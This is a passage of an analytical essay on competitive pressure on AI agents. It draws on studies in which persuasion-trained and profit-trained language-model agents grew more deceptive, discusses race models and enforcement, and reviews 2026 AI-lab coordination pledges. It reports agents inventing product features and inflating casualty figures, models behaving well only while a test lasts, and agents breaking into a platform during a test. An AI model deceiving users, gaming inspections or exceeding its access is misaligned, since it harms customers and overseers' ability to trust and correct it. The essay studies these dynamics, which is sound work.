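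The instructions in every setting required the models to be truthful. The sales agent had to stay true to the product description, the campaign agent to the biography, and the social media agent to the facts. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for specific faults. The table shows results for text feedback, which won more often on average than rejection fine-tuning.

| Setting and model | Win rate against untrained model, points above 50% | Fault | Messages with the fault, before and after training |
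|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% |
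| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The trained models won more often in every setting, and faults became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. One sales pitch invented a silicone case that the product description didn't mention. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The instructions to be truthful didn't prevent this. El and Zou didn't train any models without those instructions, so the results don't show how much the instructions helped.

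The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share, from Llama, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, from Qwen under the other training method. Some of the increases are also very small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40 per cent, but that is roughly four more misleading pitches in a thousand, and its sales barely increased.

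El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, income and similar details instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. They also asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, about the same rate as the simulated audience. This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that deception was the reason.

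Most of these measurements concern honesty, which the campaign agent's instructions required. The checker also looked for populist phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which the instructions did not rule out. A speech can be fierce or mild and still be true to the candidate's biography. This permitted language increased for both models, with both training methods and both kinds of audience, more consistently than any kind of disinformation did.

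Training could reduce a model's generosity in the same way. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's pitches volunteer something that no rule requires, such as that a cheaper product would do, and that these pitches beat ordinary ones only 40 per cent of the time. The developer keeps the winner from each pair and trains the model to reproduce the resulting mix. The share of generous pitches falls to 26 per cent after one round, 13 per cent after five and 5 per cent after ten. Every pitch could be true, and a checker like El and Zou's would find nothing wrong. If customers liked the candour and generous pitches won 60 per cent of the time, the share would grow under the same rules.

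Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a similar loss of honesty when they trained bargaining agents on profit. The agents haggled over groceries as buyers and sellers, and in some games only one side knew the other's price limit. Even before training, the better-informed agents regularly misled the other side, though rarely with outright lies. They still got less than half of the gains from trade. Training on profit made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. When buyers and sellers trained together, the deals favoured sellers and the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents had.

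*Evolving Deception* (2026), a separate study of agents bidding for work, found that agents explicitly permitted to deceive fabricated more but did not win more often. Deception can therefore increase without helping agents win, perhaps because, as with accuracy in the token market, it comes along with some other trait that training rewards.

### What buyers and developers choose

The people who decide which agents to buy and what to train them for also have latitude. A firm is free to keep an agent that passes up some profit, but it breaks no rule by switching to one that doesn't. A developer also breaks no rule by making more of the agents that sell.

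Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how choices like these could add up. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, these institutions have less reason to look after people. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems decide, and a government that relies on human officials may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist this pressure to be displaced by those who give in.

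Society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and none seizes power. The pressures also reinforce one another, since firms that grow rich by replacing people can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect those people. And trying to fix one part of the system may weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

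Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with human influence and don't discuss AI agents' latitude, but their argument carries over easily and is in one respect stronger for latitude. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that people will still own the capital when wages disappear, so they will receive most income and can tax whatever the AIs earn. It finds a future in which a few people hold most of the power much more plausible than one in which nobody does. That may be a good reply about human disempowerment, but it gives no reason to expect permissive agents to last, because the owners of capital would receive the profits from agents that never decline a gain.

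The response also doubts that competition would be strong enough. Only a few governments and AI companies would have to agree on limits, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier. If their AI advisers were truthful, they would warn these parties that they were about to lose control, and the process would be slow enough for the parties to respond. The small number of parties would also help to protect latitude. The warnings would help less, because a truthful adviser might correctly report that every agent was following its rules. Unless somebody had asked it to keep track, it would not mention that agents had become less generous.

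The same response describes a world in which competition might still prevail, with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states and hundreds of firms selling products built on the companies' models. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so sellers spend less on making the assistants truthful. Those who object launch fewer AI companies and gradually lose influence. The author presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim it is likely.

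Some evidence suggests that users reward assistants for behaviour that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a small share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude had the potential to disempower people in ways they would regret, and that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes favoured such answers too, even though its makers had trained it to value honesty and harmlessness. If developers train on ratings like these, they could favour assistants that run users' lives over assistants that hold back.

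Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that speeds the process up. In his view, they leave out the people who would organize against it, as people often have in the past. He has a point, and it applies to latitude too. Customers can resent an agent that never waives a late fee, even though no rule requires it to, and take their business elsewhere.

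But this kind of resistance depends on people dealing directly with the agents. El and Zou expect that buyers may increasingly send an AI agent to deal with the seller's agent. A buyer's agent that compares prices wouldn't resent anything, and it would have no reason to pay for a seller's generosity unless its owner had told it to value that.

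## What coordination and enforcement would have to do

If competition pushes agents to maximize, enforcement can't stop them while holding back is only permitted, because an agent that takes every possible gain breaks no rule. Inspectors could check compliance with a requirement to hold back, but that requirement would replace the agents' freedom to choose with a constraint.

Laws on working hours suggest that a rule can protect agents that want to hold back by limiting what all their competitors may do. Suppose an office promotes whoever stays latest. Nobody has to stay, but a worker who goes home at six to see her children keeps losing promotions to a colleague who stays until nine. A law that closes the office at six removes the colleague's three-hour advantage without requiring her to do anything.

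### What the rule would have to limit

Permissive agents that grow by 9 per cent a year lose ground to maximizers that grow by 10. If no agent may grow by more than 9 per cent, the permissive agents can keep pursuing their other projects without losing any share. But the cap wouldn't fully protect a permissive agent whose projects slow its growth to 7 per cent. Against a maximizer growing at 9 per cent, that agent would still fall from half of their joint total to about 14 per cent in a century.

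The comparison is weaker in another respect, because AI agents can be copied. Limiting a person's hours limits her work, but the owner of an AI agent that may run for only eight hours a day can run three copies. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, points out in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, that digital minds are very easy to copy. Their numbers could therefore grow until each had barely enough to live on, even if few people wanted that. A limit on AI agents would have to apply to everything one owner runs, such as the total number of copies or the total computing power. Even then, a maximizer would compete harder on whatever the rule didn't measure, much as a worker whose office hours are limited can take work home.

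A cap on growth would also limit the good that anyone could do, because the best act sometimes requires faster growth. An impartial maximizer that wanted to expand to open more clinics would have to stop at the cap, as would a company that was growing because it sold better medicine.

Milder rules may be enough for an agent that doesn't care about its share. If it only wants to keep what it has, the law needs to stop rivals from taking its property by force, theft or sabotage, but can let them grow as fast as they like. If the agent also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or electricity, somebody may have to reserve a portion for it. Only an agent that needs its share to hold steady, perhaps because it fears that a much larger rival will ignore the law, needs a limit on how fast its rivals grow.

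### When a rule holds

Competitors that calculate will keep a rule only if breaking it doesn't pay. Let g be the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Obeying is at least as good as breaking the rule when

p × F ≥ g.

Suppose a company can raise its profit by 6 per cent of revenue by breaking a rule, and inspectors catch one offender in four. The penalty must be at least 24 per cent of revenue to cancel the expected gain. A fine equal to the gain would still leave the company ahead by 4.5 per cent of revenue on average.

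| Situation | Gain (share of revenue) | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6% | 1 in 4 | 24% |
| Offenders hide what they do | 6% | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Hiding costs 1% of revenue | 5% | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| Offenders hide it very well | 6% | 1 in 20 | 120% |
| Outsiders take customers from companies that obey | 10% | 1 in 4 | 40% |

Concealment quickly raises the penalty needed to deter violations, but a company can't pay more than it has. If the most it can pay is 30 per cent of revenue, inspectors must catch at least one offender in five. An owner who can shut down an agent that gets caught and start another under a new name may pay nothing at all. In that case, more inspection doesn't help, so the penalty has to fall on the owner.

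AI agents may be unusually good at concealment, since a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. But inspectors can read an agent's logs or run a copy of it on a staged case, which they can't do with an employee. Which matters more will probably depend on whether the staged case looks real to the agent. In the vending machine simulations, the models often suspected that the situation wasn't real. Management there also ignored every complaint, so the expected penalty was zero anyway.

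Competitors beyond the rule's reach make it harder to enforce in two ways. They face no penalty, so they do whatever is profitable. They also increase what other companies lose by obeying. In the last row of the table, a company that obeys loses the 6 per cent it could have gained and another 4 per cent to outsiders, so the penalty must be larger to make it comply.

The urgency depends on how much faster the outsiders grow. With the earlier gap of one point a year, outsiders that start with 1 per cent of all resources take about 500 years to reach half. If they grow by 20 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 10, they take about 53. A government can make some outsiders follow a rule by barring them from selling to its citizens unless they comply, as governments do with cars and food. This doesn't work on outsiders that don't want to sell there.

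### A race that every team would rather run slowly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a contest in which holding back means taking precautions. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

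A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity e ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters in the race. Skill mostly decides the winner when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

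Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because an AI works with probability s and a rival's success costs the team e. But each of n equal teams already wins 1/n of the time, and those wins are now riskier, which costs the team ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

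s = µ / (e × n).

They take full precautions if this is 1 or more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and so face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. At e = 0 no team cuts safety, however many teams there are.

The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 2 according to the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive.

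| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The modellers were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival must take risks too. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader lowers its safety to 0.3, because its rival could then draw level only by dropping every precaution.

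These effects have exceptions. When skill matters little (low µ) and enmity (e) is also low, it can be safer for teams to know all the capabilities than only their own. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if they know all the capabilities and 56 per cent if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

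In the model with two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses s = 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both agreed to take full precautions, each could expect 0.5. A team that secretly broke the agreement would do best to lower s from 1 to about 0.82, which would let it win two races in three and expect 0.54. It would gain only about 0.04 because it would bear the added risk of disaster if it won. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, a penalty worth 0.18 of a successful project would be enough to deter cheating. But the first AI in the model is extremely powerful, so the winner may be able to refuse the penalty. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a cheat before the race ended.

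Inspection could reveal how strong each team is, and that kind of knowledge raises the risk in most rows of the table. An inspector would avoid most of this problem by certifying only that a team was taking its precautions.

Every team in this race loses from a disaster, so all of them would gain from an enforceable agreement. A resource maximizer that outgrows a permissive agent suffers no such loss, and a rival that values growth for its own sake would lose by slowing down. Neither would agree to a rule that protects other agents' freedom not to maximize, so someone else would have to impose it.

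### What AI developers have pledged

The companies that build the most capable AI models have spent 2026 trying to agree on coordination of this kind. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, Semafor reported. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge for cases in which it has no significant lead over a competitor. In those cases, a constraint that could have made Anthropic lose its position became something close to a permission, since the company may still pause but has not bound itself to.

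In June, the company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

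How much enforcement the companies need depends on whether they are in a true prisoner's dilemma. If each company would rather slow down with the others than race ahead of them, it only has to be sure that the others are slowing down. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would race ahead even if it were sure, so an agreement also needs a penalty for racing ahead.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan that dealt mainly with detection (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements worldwide. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*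 (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

Competing companies could not simply sign a contract to hold back, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. A writer in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic wanted guidance from regulators on what safety cooperation the law permits. The antitrust concern is reasonable, because simulated vending machine owners raised the price of water when they agreed to hold back.

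On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor can raise the probability of detection, p, to nearly 1, but the expected penalty, p × F, is still zero if the penalty F is zero. Other laws might supply a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might risk a similar case.

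CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the newest step. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim to" have the board committees review their compliance by then. Neither the accord nor these deadlines limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

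Amodei asked for such limits on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with five elements, including audits and a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic also announced that it would start training its next large model in January instead of November. OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It also says that a pause by OpenAI earlier in the year hurt the company's competitive position.

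Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. There may be technical reasons for the difference, but it looks like a company that would wait two weeks on its own would accept roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay took place. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the waiting period. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk is an example of the penalty condition, although the law behind it protects investors.

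Evaluators inside the companies should make such claims easier to check, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators everything an employee would see. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. In the table's terms, the chance of detection has risen since September, but by less than the companies promised.

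### From companies to agents

Agreement should be easier among AI developers than among the agents they build. Half a dozen companies can send representatives to one meeting, their locations are known, and months pass between their major releases. Agents could number in the millions, and an owner can copy one to another country in minutes. Developers also share a fear of disaster, as the teams in the race model do, while a greedy trading agent and a generous one have no such fear in common.

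The developers' pledges cover how quickly companies build models and how they guard against hacking or biological weapons. A company could keep every pledge and still sell an agent that never passes up a lawful profit. Developers still seem to be the right place to apply a rule about agents, because a limit on copies or computing power is much easier to enforce on the few companies that supply them. Such a rule would fail to the extent that people could run equally good agents on their own machines.

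### The dangers of limiting competition

A cap on competition needs an enforcer strong enough to punish the strongest competitor, and no one would be able to cap the enforcer itself. Carlsmith, who thinks growth-seeking values may have a real advantage, says people might respond by forbidding anyone to create agents with such values, or by limiting reproduction, technical progress and the build-up of weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

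Carlsmith fears that limiting competition could lead to totalitarian control, stagnation, or guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. People who favour control tend to imagine their preferred version of it and may get a much worse one. He also doubts that anyone has enough foresight, because selection happens at many levels at once, including inside the body meant to stop it, where officials who seek power may be promoted over those who don't. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of limiting competition, at least from agents that want only to grow.

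An enforcer with wide latitude could decline to enforce a rule whenever enforcement was difficult, and competitors would soon learn to make it difficult. An enforcer that maximized its own resources would sell exemptions. Enforcers would need constraints, such as a duty to treat all offenders alike. Most agents could therefore have latitude only if the few enforcing the rules had very little.

The case for such strong measures is weaker if companies already benefit from restraint. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies become interested in the practice when those recruits tell them why. He calls this a race to the top, though he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but customers and employees can clearly put pressure on a company in ways that regulators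 don't.

Liability law can do the same. If an agent's lies bring in 6 per cent of revenue at its customers' expense, and a court orders full compensation every time, lying isn't profitable. If only one victim in four sues, courts have to award four times the loss, for the same reason that the fine had to reach 24 per cent. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation and thinks neither is enough alone. Liability supports constraints more directly than latitude, since nobody can sue an agent for taking a lawful profit. But it still limits the maximizer's advantage to what the maximizer can gain lawfully.

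A coalition of restrained agents may also be able to contain a rival without imitating it. Suppose the coalition holds 95 per cent of all resources, a fast-growing outsider holds 5, and containing the outsider takes as much as it owns. The coalition has to devote about 5 per cent of its resources to defence, and its members can use the rest as they like. If the outsider grows by 10 per cent a year and the coalition by 9, the outsider's share takes about 80 years to reach 10 per cent. Each member would be tempted to leave defence to the others, but a refusal to contribute is easy to see. With detection nearly certain, a penalty slightly larger than the contribution is enough to deter refusal, and losing the coalition's protection would probably be a larger penalty than that.

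Amodei takes a similar approach to China. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with it while keeping limits on chip exports, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A coalition can contain a rival in this way as long as it controls something the rival needs and can't yet make for itself.
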